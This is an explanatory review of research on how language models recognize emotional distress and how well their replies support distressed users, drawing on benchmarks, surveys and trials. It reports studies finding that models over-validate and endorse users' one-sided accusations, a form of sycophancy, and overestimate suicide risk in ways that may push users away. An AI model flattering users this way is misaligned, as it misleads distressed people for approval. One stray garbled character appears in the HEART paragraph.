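# The gap between recognizing distress and acting well on it in language models

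## Recognition, response and effect on the person

Most people use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, for work, homework or recipes, but some write to them about grief, loneliness, panic or thoughts of suicide. Distress here means any painful emotional state, from everyday upset to a crisis with risk of self-harm. Current models often identify distress correctly but give a response that is incomplete, generic or too agreeable. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) call this the recognition-action gap. In *DistressBench*, their test built on simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, models omitted a needed step toward help in 35.3% of the crises they had recognized.

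### One message, four steps

The following message is invented:

> They gave the promotion to Dana. I know she went to our manager behind my back and sabotaged me. She's wanted this for a year. I've put in six years here. Nothing matters any more.

A chatbot has to get four things right to help this person. The first is recognizing the emotion, which here is anger, humiliation and something close to despair. A reply that opens with tips on negotiating a raise misses all three.

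A model that recognizes distress also has to judge how serious the situation is and what response it calls for. "Nothing matters any more" may be what a tired person types on a bad evening, or it may be as close as this person will come to mentioning suicide. The message alone doesn't show which, so the model should ask. A model can label the emotion "despair", get full marks on an emotion test, and still treat the message as a figure of speech.

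Choosing a reply is separate from recognizing distress. When a researcher asks a model to assess the message, it may answer that the risk is unclear and that a helper should ask about suicidal thoughts. Given the same message in an ordinary chat, the same model may write three warm paragraphs about office politics without asking any questions. The reply's effect on the person is also separate from its quality. A user may stop reading halfway through an answer that a clinician would fully approve, and a clumsy answer might lead someone to phone their sister.

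Researchers cannot observe the first two steps directly. They either ask the model which emotion is present and how severe it is, or infer recognition from the reply. Inference is difficult because a reply can respond fittingly to despair without using the word. The clinicians who checked replies for Rein and colleagues agreed least on whether a reply showed recognition. Nobody had specified whether it must name the distress or may show recognition implicitly.

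### What a reply can contain

Emotional validation means telling a person that their feeling is understandable, without judging whether their account of events is right. A chatbot validates when it says, "Six years is a long time, and it makes sense that this hurts." Endorsement means agreeing with the person's account of causes, or with their moral judgment of somebody else. A chatbot that says "Dana stabbed you in the back" is endorsing the user's judgment of Dana with only the user's word about what happened.

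Validating a person's feelings is easy to confuse with endorsing their beliefs or plans, because both sound kind. Over-validation means going from validating the feelings to uncritically endorsing the beliefs or plans. It is one form of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) scored 8,930 chatbot replies on nine behaviors and found that the comforting behaviors and the endorsing ones were almost uncorrelated (0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The warmth of a reply is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it also takes the user's side.

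Reappraisal offers another interpretation of the situation to change its emotional effect, such as that the manager may have had reasons unrelated to Dana. De-escalation lowers the intensity of an acute state, or the urge to act on it, perhaps by suggesting that the user wait until morning before writing to the whole department. Referral directs the person to human help, such as a crisis line, a doctor or a friend. One short reply can do several of these things. A good reply to the message above would probably validate the hurt, leave the question of Dana open, ask plainly about the last sentence, and say where to find help tonight if the answer is worrying.

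### Three kinds of evidence

Recognition scores measure how closely a model's emotion label or risk estimate matches a reference label from human annotators or from the person who wrote the message. A high score shows that the model can extract the relevant information from the text, but not that this information affects its reply.

Replies may be rated by users, uninvolved readers, clinicians or other language models. Some raters give an overall impression, while others use a rubric, a list of separately checkable criteria, often weighted by importance. Ratings can show what a reply contains, what it leaves out and how it strikes a reader, but not how it affects the person in distress. Rein and colleagues do not claim that scores on their test correlate with real-world harm, and they describe the link between their rubric score and clinicians' overall judgment of a reply as weak.

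An outcome is a measured change in a person's mood, loneliness, symptoms or behavior. The most informative studies of outcomes are randomized trials, which decide by chance who uses a system so that the groups start out alike. *Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* (2026) reports a trial among university students with psychological distress, in which using the agent was associated with improvements in anxiety, depression, wellbeing and life satisfaction. A trial like this can show that a product helped the participants, but usually not which feature of its replies helped them. Students who felt a stronger therapeutic bond with the agent also improved more, but the bond was not randomly assigned, and some students may have warmed to the agent because they were already getting better.

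A user's statement that a chatbot "helped" should be counted as a rating, although it sounds like an outcome. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of school pupils in England. In the survey, 55.9% of those who had used AI for mental health support and rated it called it helpful, but 63.2% of users said they had wanted additional support. Neither figure measures whether the pupils felt better a month later.

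### Whose standard

"Acting well" can mean giving users what they prefer, doing what a clinician would judge right, or leaving the person better off later. A reply can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. The person who wrote the invented message might prefer a reply that condemns Dana. A clinician might fault that reply for endorsing an accusation without evidence and for ignoring the message's last sentence. Whether the person is better off in a month depends on things neither the person nor the clinician can see, including what happens at work on Monday.

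Chi and colleagues found evidence for the first of these splits. They had GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, answer about 3,000 Reddit posts three times: with no special instruction, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. The friend instruction raised endorsement and the therapist instruction lowered it, but lay readers rated the versions similarly helpful and desirable. These readers also caught only 60% of the endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both marked. Readers' preferences are a poor guide to whether a behavior is present if they do not notice it.

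Preferences also depend on things outside the reply. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants chose whether to share a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI, but the researchers then assigned them to one at random for a five-minute text conversation. Participants rated AI support above human support only if they had chosen the AI beforehand. A satisfaction score therefore reflects the user's expectations as well as the quality of the text.

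Clinicians disagree among themselves, so their judgment is an imperfect standard too. The case for putting it first is still strong when there is a risk of suicide, because leaving out a crisis number can do far more harm than striking a disappointing tone. The case is much weaker when somebody wants to complain about a bad day.

### How researchers score replies

Developers also train models on human preferences. Usually, people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher on the reward model. If the people comparing replies tend to favor agreement, this procedure rewards agreement regardless of its effect on users.

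Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so most large studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' replies. The judge is given the conversation, the reply and a criterion ("the reply asks directly about suicidal thoughts"), and rates the reply on that criterion. This makes it practical to score thousands of replies on many criteria. Researchers assess whether the judge can be trusted by checking how closely its ratings agree with those of human experts on a sample.

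Raw agreement is misleading for this purpose. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, had two people read 370 ChatGPT conversations and mark which ones concerned mental health. They agreed on 94%. But most of the conversations had nothing to do with mental health, so two people marking at random, each flagging about one in ten, would have agreed more than 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

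κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of items on which the raters agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance alone. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With A at 0.94 and C at about 0.83, kappa is 0.65, which is well below the raw agreement of 94% but within the range of 0.6 to 0.8 that researchers commonly call "substantial".

In *DistressBench*, Rein and colleagues report a kappa of 0.732 between a panel of three LLM judges and individual clinicians, compared with 0.640 between one clinician and another. This doesn't show that the panel knows more than the clinicians, because, as the researchers point out, a majority vote of three reduces the effect of any single rater's errors. Kappa is also unstable when a behavior is rare, since a few disagreements can then change it substantially. It measures only agreement, so two raters who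 share a mistaken idea of good support will still agree closely.

To compare results across studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores spread around their average. The most common form of this standardized effect size is Cohen's d, where by a rough convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Before any conversation took place, participants in Shi and colleagues' study expected more emotional support from a human than from an AI, by 0.79 points on average. This gap had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points across participants, which gives a d of 0.43. The same paper cites a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of earlier studies, that put the advantage of AI over humans in writing short empathic replies at 0.55. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average AI reply in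 those studies was rated higher than roughly 71% of the human ones. This medium-sized difference in ratings is no basis for expecting a similar difference in anybody's depression.

### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) found published estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users. Their own estimate is about 27%. Polls averaged 19% when they verified respondents' identity and about 36% when they did not, which suggests that careless respondents or bots inflated some of the higher figures.

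The better recent surveys suggest that between a tenth and a sixth of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or mental health. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10% said they ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice", and 4% for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that use for emotional support falls sharply with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those over 65. About a week later, a survey by the health policy organization KFF, which Bodner and colleagues include in their review, asked about mental health or emotional wellbeing and found 16%. In Britain, polling for Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* found much higher use, peaking at 64% among people aged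 25 to 34.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 in a large November 2025 survey had at some point used a chatbot for mental health advice. In the large English school survey by Okechukwu and colleagues, which ran from February to May 2025 and covered only the past year, the figure was 2.7%. Country and date explain part of the difference, but the framing of the question probably explains more. Okechukwu and colleagues asked pupils where they had gone for mental health support and listed AI among many sources, including specialist services. A teenager who complained to ChatGPT about a friend might well not count that as mental health support.

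Counting conversations instead of people also gives estimates that depend on the definition of mental health use. McBain and colleagues classified 620,699 ChatGPT conversations and found that 0.21% concerned mental health if a real person had to be explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% if any mental health content counted.

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 adults and found that the odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms were 29% higher among those who used AI at least daily. The survey counted AI use for any purpose, most of it unrelated to emotional support, and measured use and symptoms only once, so it cannot show which came first. Distress may well lead people to use chatbots. In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a study of 584 adults who already used generative AI, 29.3%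 had used it for emotional support or coping advice, and the share was 47.0% among those in severe distress.

*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help. For depression, the figures are 36% and 17%. These are opinions about other people, and a third of respondents were unsure whether chatbots help or hurt those who use them for depression.

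*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used repeated survey data to imitate a randomized trial and so get closer to cause and effect. Adults who used AI several times a week or more scored 0.18 points lower at follow-up on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, than comparable adults who used it less. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.94 points lower to 0.59 points higher. This makes a large average harm from AI use in general unlikely. However, only 16% of the original respondents completed the follow-up, and the researchers do not rule out harm to vulnerable people.

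## How well models recognize emotion and distress

By the start of 2025, leading models were scoring higher than the average human test-taker on the standard written tests about emotions. Models do far worse when they have to match what a real person reported feeling during a conversation. There is much less evidence on how well they understand indirect hints of suicidal thinking.

### Four kinds of test item

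The simplest task is labelling the emotion in a text. Most datasets use labels from annotators, who can only guess what the writer felt. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) took the labels from the writers themselves. The researchers collected 33,679 Reddit posts in which people had named their own feelings, hid the emotion words and had 14 language models fill them in. One writer had just won a film role and worried that the director would discover their lack of acting experience. The hidden word was "afraid". "Scared" would also fit but would fail an exact match, so the researchers also broke each word down into eight basic emotions and compared those. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, had low accuracy on the exact word, though some captured the basic emotions behind it.

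Other tests leave the emotion unstated, so the model has to infer it from the situation. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gives an example from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU). An unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answer is relief.

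Risk grading means placing a message or a case description on a scale of severity. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale for single messages that separates harmless figures of speech ("Work is killing me today") from distress, self-injury and suicidal intent. Suicidal intent has five levels, from a passive wish to die to a plan or a past attempt. "Nothing matters any more", the last line of the invented message about Dana, could count as distress, which includes hopelessness, or as the lowest level of suicidal intent. Models have erred towards caution on such tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT-4 rated suicidal thoughts in written cases as more likely than mental health professionals did, according to *Suicide Risk Assessments Through the Eyes of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus ChatGPT-4*. Its ratings fell between the 59th and 78th percentiles of the professionals' ratings, while those of the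 older ChatGPT-3.5 stayed close to the professionals' average.

Finally, some tests cover what to do about an emotion. In an item from the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), Surbhi starts a job where nobody is particularly friendly. The test-taker picks the most effective of four actions: seeing friends outside work, concentrating on the job, making an effort to talk to people, or leaving.

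### Five standard tests

Psychologists use tests to measure emotional intelligence, the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions. In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel and colleagues gave five of these tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. The lowest-scoring model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%.

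| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | The emotion a character most likely feels, or its likely cause | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends (Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test) | The pair of emotions a character feels | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | The most effective action for someone in an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation (Geneva Emotional Competence Test) | Two thoughts to have in an upsetting situation of one's own at work | 86% | 56% |
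| GECo Management (from the same test) | What to do about an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

The human samples consisted mainly of students, university staff and paid online workers, so the results don't show how models compare with therapists. They may also slightly overstate the models' advantage. The GECo tests ask people to choose what they would most likely think or do, and some probably reported their habits instead of their best judgment. When Schlegel and colleagues later gave the original tests, two of them in short versions, to 467 British and American adults, the average was 62%, still far below the models' scores.

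In the second part of the study, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests. The researchers first gave it the right answers to the items it had missed, then told it to write new scenarios, each with answer options and a correct answer. To check whether it had merely paraphrased the originals, they had 434 people compare the new scenarios with the old ones. These raters judged only 12% of the 105 new scenarios to be close to any original.

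The 467 adults then took both versions of a test. Their average scores were almost the same, 62% on the originals and 63% on the new items, but some individual tests differed widely, in opposite directions. The new STEM was far too easy, with a score of 93% compared with 69% on the original, and the new GEMOK-Blends was much harder, at 47% compared with 68%. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that a model can draft test items but cannot replace the pilot studies that identify bad ones. Even so, ChatGPT-4 needed to do more than recall a published answer key, because it had to invent emotional situations and work out which answer fitted each.

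### Choosing an action from a list

Three of the five tests, the STEM and both parts of the GECo, cover managing emotions. GECo Management is closest to a chatbot's position, because the test-taker has to help somebody else. In one item, a colleague who is losing his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The five options include listening until he has calmed down a bit, at the risk of being late, and offering to find time later in the week. Models picked the right option in 75% of such items, so they often have the knowledge to choose a sensible response to an upset person.

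But the item gives the model much of the solution, since it describes the colleague as sad and desperate and lists the right action among the options. A distressed person who writes to a chatbot may ask only for help with an email to their boss. The model then has to notice the distress, treat it as more urgent than the email, and come up with a response on its own. The high scores make it unlikely that models answer distressed users badly simply because they don't know what helps, but the scores are a poor guide to what a model will write when it has no options to choose from.

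*EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests understanding and application separately, using 400 multiple-choice questions available in English and Chinese. In the understanding half, the model picks a character's emotion and then its cause. Many of these questions are designed to mislead a model that relies on common associations. In one, a teacher gives F as his highest mark because it stands for "full", so a student who gets an F feels proud, but the models typically answered "disappointment". In the application half, the model picks the most effective thing to do or say. In one question, Peter's best friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. The best answer is a light joke in return, but the models tended to choose an apology and a promise to improve.

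GPT-4, the best model in that early-2024 study, got about 60% of the English understanding questions right and 76% of the application questions. The higher application score doesn't mean that it was better at acting than at understanding, because the understanding questions are harder to guess. They count as correct only if the emotion and the cause are both right, so random guessing gets about 3% on understanding and 24% on application. The average human participant beat GPT-4 on both types of question, though only narrowly on application.

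The original EQ-Bench also tested recognition, by asking models to predict how intensely the characters in a dialogue felt various emotions. Paech (2023) found in *EQ-Bench* that scores correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The test may therefore have measured little beyond general ability.

The third version of EQ-Bench scores replies instead. Models respond in difficult role-plays, and an LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compares their responses in pairs on eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight and whether the response validates or challenges appropriately. The benchmark converts the results into an Elo score, a relative rating best known from chess. On the conventional Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. A high Elo score shows that the judge preferred a model's responses to other models'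 responses, but all of them may still leave out something important.

### Rating replies to suicidal statements

The Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2), a common training tool for mental health professionals, tests whether people can tell good replies from bad ones. Test-takers read 24 remarks by a suicidal patient, each with two possible replies from a clinician, and rate every reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). In one item, the patient doubts that anyone cares whether they are alive or dead, and the clinician either says that the patient seems to feel isolated or asks why the patient thinks no one cares any more. The score is the sum of the differences between the test-taker's ratings and those of a panel of suicide experts, so a lower score is better.

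In July 2024, McBain, Cantor and colleagues gave the test to three models for *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, ChatGPT-4o 45.7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.5, where lower is better. In earlier studies, doctoral students in clinical psychology had scored 45.4 and experienced crisis-line volunteers 47.5. Counselors with master's degrees had scored 54.7 before training and 41.0 after it, still worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A later systematic review, *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, lists the same model scores. These models are now several generations old.

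All three models were too lenient. On average they rated the replies 0.6 to 0.9 points higher than the experts did, and ChatGPT-4o gave a higher rating to 40 of the 48 replies. Their ratings still correlated with the experts' at between 0.81 and 0.96, so they could mostly tell the better replies from the worse ones, but they were too ready to approve the weak ones. That is a problem for anyone who uses a language model to judge other models' replies to suicidal users. McBain and colleagues also caution that skill in judging replies may not carry over to a conversation with somebody who is suicidal.

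Newer crisis tests mostly score the model's own replies. *K-Bench* (2026) tested 33 models in high-risk mental health conversations, and overall scores were close to the maximum. The average for self-harm was 92.3, although the lowest score was 48.4. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, while Claude Fable 5 led on a separate measure of clinical judgment and how well the model explores the risk.

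*Introducing CARE*, from the journaling app company Rosebud, scores models out of 3 on recognizing a crisis and, separately, on the quality of their intervention. Most of the recent models it lists scored about the same on both. However, Grok 4.7 scored 3 for recognition and 2.4 for intervention, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 2.7 and 2.2. The test has only five scenarios of one message each, so these differences are weak evidence.

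### Labels from the people who felt the emotions

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) compared the emotions models predicted with those users reported. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with chatbots and marked shifts in their mood as they went, using a list of 20 emotion words. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then predicted these marks from the transcripts. The researchers scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that were right with the share of the person's labels that the model found, and has a maximum of 1. Ten models scored between 0.13 and 0.14, and even with partial credit for similar emotions, the best reached only 0.28.

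These numbers are far below 81%, but the task is much less forgiving. The list contains near-synonyms such as "jittery" and "nervous". Marking a mood shift was optional, so a model could presumably lose points for naming a feeling that the person had but didn't mark. People also find it hard to tell from a transcript what somebody else wanted. When three human annotators guessed which replies the participants had preferred in seven of the conversations, one did no better than chance.

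More worryingly, the models did worse with participants who had a mental health diagnosis. With partial credit, they averaged 0.20 for this group and 0.31 for participants without a diagnosis, and all eleven models showed this drop. They were also less accurate in conversations that left the person in a worse mood. Only five participants had a diagnosis, so a few unusual people could account for much of the difference, and Lubrano and colleagues suspect that the word list suits people with some diagnoses poorly. The results still matter because a chatbot for emotional support would talk largely to people like those the models did worst with.

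### Limits of recognition tests

Some models may have seen the test items during training. The full item lists of the STEU, the STEM and GEMOK-Blends are available online, and Sabour and colleagues put the EmoBench questions online too. A model that has memorized the answers can score well without inferring anything. Memorization probably doesn't explain all of Schlegel and colleagues' results, since the models did best on GECo Regulation, whose items are under copyright and harder to find.

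Most tests also allow only one correct answer, even where feelings are ambiguous. In a GEMOK-Blends item, Rachel laughs with her friends at a concert and wishes that the moment would last forever. The options include "happiness and pleasure", "joy and happiness" and "pleasure and interest". The answer key is based on research linking cues to emotions, and someone in Rachel's position might well disagree with it. Sabour and colleagues deliberately removed such ambiguity from EmoBench by rewriting one option to be impractical whenever two seemed equally good. This made the answers reliable, with a kappa of 0.85 among the annotators, but it excluded the mixed and unclear feelings that people often bring to a chatbot.

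Third-person stories make recognition easier as well, because a reliable narrator supplies the relevant facts. A test item about the lost promotion would state whether Dana had really gone behind her colleague's back. The user's message gives only one side, and the user may leave out the worst part.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Wang, Bhanushali and colleagues, 2025) reviews eight studies from 2023 and 2024 and warns that testing a model on tasks without context can give an oversimplified picture of its abilities. Two of the studies, both on ChatGPT-3.5, illustrate this. In one, the model described the feelings of characters in 20 emotional scenes and scored higher than a French reference sample of 750 people. In the other, psychiatric outpatients used it for two weeks, and some complained that it made recommendations before it had understood their symptoms.

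Indirect distress is even harder to test. Mental health workers in Singapore told Tan and colleagues that young people write "sewer slide" for suicide and "barcode" for self-harm scars. A model that has learned emotions from plain descriptions may miss such phrases. Experts also disagree about what indirect messages mean and what response they require. Three clinicians and three peer-support workers each labelled 30 messages for intent, purpose and the best kind of response. On average, two people from the same profession shared only a little over half of their labels.

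Tan and colleagues built a separate automated reference for each of the six practitioners instead of a single answer key. GPT-5.6 Terra's replies fully satisfied one peer-support reference in 90.5% of cases and another in 64.8%, partly because some references require more elements than others. When a reply falls short of a reference, the score does not show whether the model missed the hint or understood it and responded differently from that practitioner.

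## Whether better recognition brings better everyday support

A model that answers an upset person badly may have misread the feeling, or read it correctly and chosen a poor reply. Researchers can tell these failures apart by testing the same models on both recognizing emotions and giving support. Most of this work concerns ordinary upset, such as a forgotten anniversary or a tactless colleague. So far it gives little reason to expect models that name emotions more accurately to give better support.

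### Nine models, two rankings

The most direct comparison comes from FACET, a test with 480 items in English and Chinese. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nine models. Of the items, 300 have an answer key. In these, the model names an emotion that a speaker expresses or hides, predicts how somebody will feel, picks the most fitting response to an awkward social situation, or grades a suicide risk. For the emotion items, it chooses from 62 labels. In the remaining items, which measure "interaction", the model writes one reply to an upset user.

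A judge then compares two models' replies to the same message on one of five qualities: matching the user's tone, showing understanding, helping the user explore the feeling, helping the user manage it, and sounding natural. The researchers convert these verdicts into Elo ratings, as the third version of EQ-Bench does. In chess, a player with rating A should beat a player with rating B with the probability

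P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and more if the result was a surprise. FACET uses a variant called TrueSkill, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and counts a large win for more than a narrow one. The chess formula therefore no longer predicts win rates well. In English, the Chinese model Kimi-k2 finished 314 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 should have won 14% of their comparisons by the formula, but it won 1.4%, excluding draws.

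The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the nine models being compared. It judged each pair of replies in both orders, without model names. Lv and colleagues chose it after comparing several candidate judges with three psychologists on a sample of 75 questions. Gemini's kappa with the psychologists was 0.64, slightly below GPT-5's 0.67, but it agreed with them more than GPT-5 did on naturalness (0.57 against 0.43), where every candidate's agreement was lowest. It was also instructed to mark down English replies of more than 300 words.

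In English, GPT-5 got 53.78% of the keyed items right, the second-best result, but ranked eighth in interaction. Kimi-k2 ranked first in interaction with 46.89% right. One Chinese item shows how replies can differ even when both models have understood the feeling. A woman has prepared a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary, and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, the top model in Chinese, pointed out that contrast. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of optional solutions.

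### The rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models, with d as the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The published English results give these ranks:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank | Interaction rating | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
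| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.44% | 1 | 1041 | 7 | 36 |
| GPT-5 | 53.78% | 2 | 949 | 8 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.39% | 3 | 1079 | 6 | 9 |
| Doubao-seed-1.6 | 49.67% | 4 | 1080 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 47.06% | 5 | 1089 | 4 | 1 |
| Kimi-k2 | 46.89% | 6 | 1263 | 1 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.00% | 7 | 1164 | 2 | 25 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.67% | 8 | 1150 | 3 | 25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.78% | 9 | 891 | 9 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 158, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 158) / (9 × 80) = −0.32. The same calculation for Chinese gives −0.30.

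In this sample, the models that recognized more tended to write slightly worse replies, but nine models are too few to establish a relation. If the two abilities were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about four times in ten. With nine models, ρ has to be beyond roughly ±0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Removing a single model, Qwen3, which came last on both lists, changes ρ to −0.88. The Chinese figure comes from the same nine models, so it is not independent confirmation. A rough 95% confidence interval for the English figure runs from −0.8 to 0.4, which is compatible with a negative relation, no relation or a modest positive one, but hardly with a strong positive one.

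*HEART* (2026), by contrast, gives indirect evidence that models better at recognition also give better support. For each of its 300 emotional-support dialogues, 16 language models and three people each wrote the next reply. Human judges and a panel of language models then compared the replies in pairs. GPT-5 ranked first and Kimi K2 fifth. Across 15 of the models, ratings correlated at 0.70 with an index of general ability that combines knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Scores on the original EQ-Bench, a recognition test, correlated almost perfectly with general ability, so good recognizers would probably do well in HEART too. But models with the same general ability can差 differ in the support they give. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview have the same index score, yet o3 rated more than 115 points higher in HEART.

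### Hidden feelings and exaggerated risk

Models are worse at recognizing emotions when people hide them. In one FACET dialogue, Mary has found out that her husband deletes his chats with an ex-girlfriend. He plays it down, and she replies that he and the ex seem to be having such a nice chat that perhaps she should keep out of their way. The answer key labels her emotion as dissatisfaction or anger. In English, GPT-5 identified 60% of openly expressed emotions but only 32% of hidden ones, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 38%. The scoring explains part of the difficulty, since the 62 labels include "annoyance", "irritability", "resentment" and "dissatisfaction", and a near miss gets no credit.

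The errors have a pattern, though. In another item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying why, and the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labelled this as grievance, a passive hurt, but the experts saw aversion or dissatisfaction. A model that recognizes only hurt will probably console a person who is angry and wants to push back.

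Models differed most on grading suicide risk. In English, accuracy ranged from 42% for Qwen3 to 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 at 64%. In Chinese, it ranged from 34% to 77%. When the signals conflicted, most models overestimated the danger. Several assigned an elevated risk to a user who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a vacation. Lv and colleagues warn that this caution can push away users who are not in an emergency.

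### Asking, reflecting, reassuring and suggesting

A supporter who reads the emotion accurately still has to choose what to say. In reply to the invented message about the promotion that went to Dana, a supporter could ask a question ("What did your manager tell you?"), reflect the feeling ("It sounds as if six years counted for nothing"), reassure ("You've clearly done good work") or suggest something ("You could ask for the reasons in writing"). Researchers call these support strategies.

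Most research on support strategies uses labels from ESConv, a dataset of 1,053 typed conversations introduced in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). Online workers described their own problems, usually current ones, to other workers who had passed a training course. The course drew on the psychologist Clara Hill's theory of helping skills, in which a helper explores the problem with the person, leads them to insight and then helps them act. Liu and colleagues replaced insight with comforting because reinterpreting somebody's feelings is risky for inexperienced helpers.

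Supporters chose a strategy before writing each message. Questions made up 21% of their messages, reassurance 16%, suggestions 16% and reflections of feeling 8%. They asked most of their questions early and made more suggestions once they knew the situation. The average intensity of the seekers' emotion fell from 4.0 to 2.1 on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence that the method works, because a conversation usually had to show a fall of at least one point to be included.

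The evidence that timing matters is better. Liu and colleagues built two versions of a small chatbot. One predicted a fitting strategy for each turn, and the other drew strategies at random in the same overall proportions. In 100 comparisons, people preferred the first version's support 56 times and the second's 36 times. The lead was larger for helpful suggestions (48 to 27) than for comforting (47 to 39). Comfort seems to do little harm at the wrong moment, while advice depends on understanding the problem.

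Large language models tend to pick the same few strategies whatever the user needs. According to *SweetieChat* (2024), they favor offering hope, reassurance and suggestions, and they move to solutions before exploring the problem. *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also describes low accuracy in planning strategies and a considerable bias towards particular ones. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) makes the same point, but it and *SweetieChat* both rely on a 2024 analysis by Kang and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence.

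*HEART* compares models with human supporters on the same dialogues, measuring how often they use each of 15 strategies. Among the human supporters, the most common strategy appeared 60 percentage points more often than the rarest. Among model families, the difference was 71 to 80 points, because the models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement. This reliance was clearest in 20 dialogues where the person seeking support was angry or rejected help. Human supporters more often named the tension or set a boundary, while the models kept reassuring and solving problems.

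Newer models show a similar preference. For *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026) collected 162 replies from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 54 simulated messages about everyday difficulties. The messages ranged from raw venting to practical requests. Two coders with clinical training sorted the content of the replies:

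| Content | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Acknowledging and validating | 89.5% |
| Suggestions for handling the emotion | 84.6% |
| Explaining the emotion | 67.3% |
| Practical suggestions | 49.4% |
| Questions and invitations to reflect | 35.2% |
| Naming an emotion the user had not named | 32.1% |

All of these were first replies, when the ESConv supporters mostly asked questions. The models usually explained the feeling and gave advice straight away. They also differed a lot from one another. Claude invited the user to explore in about two thirds of its replies, while Gemini did so in fewer than one in ten and often supplied an emotion word of its own. Notsu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which chatbots made more than twice as many suggestions as licensed therapists and asked half as many questions inviting the person to say more.

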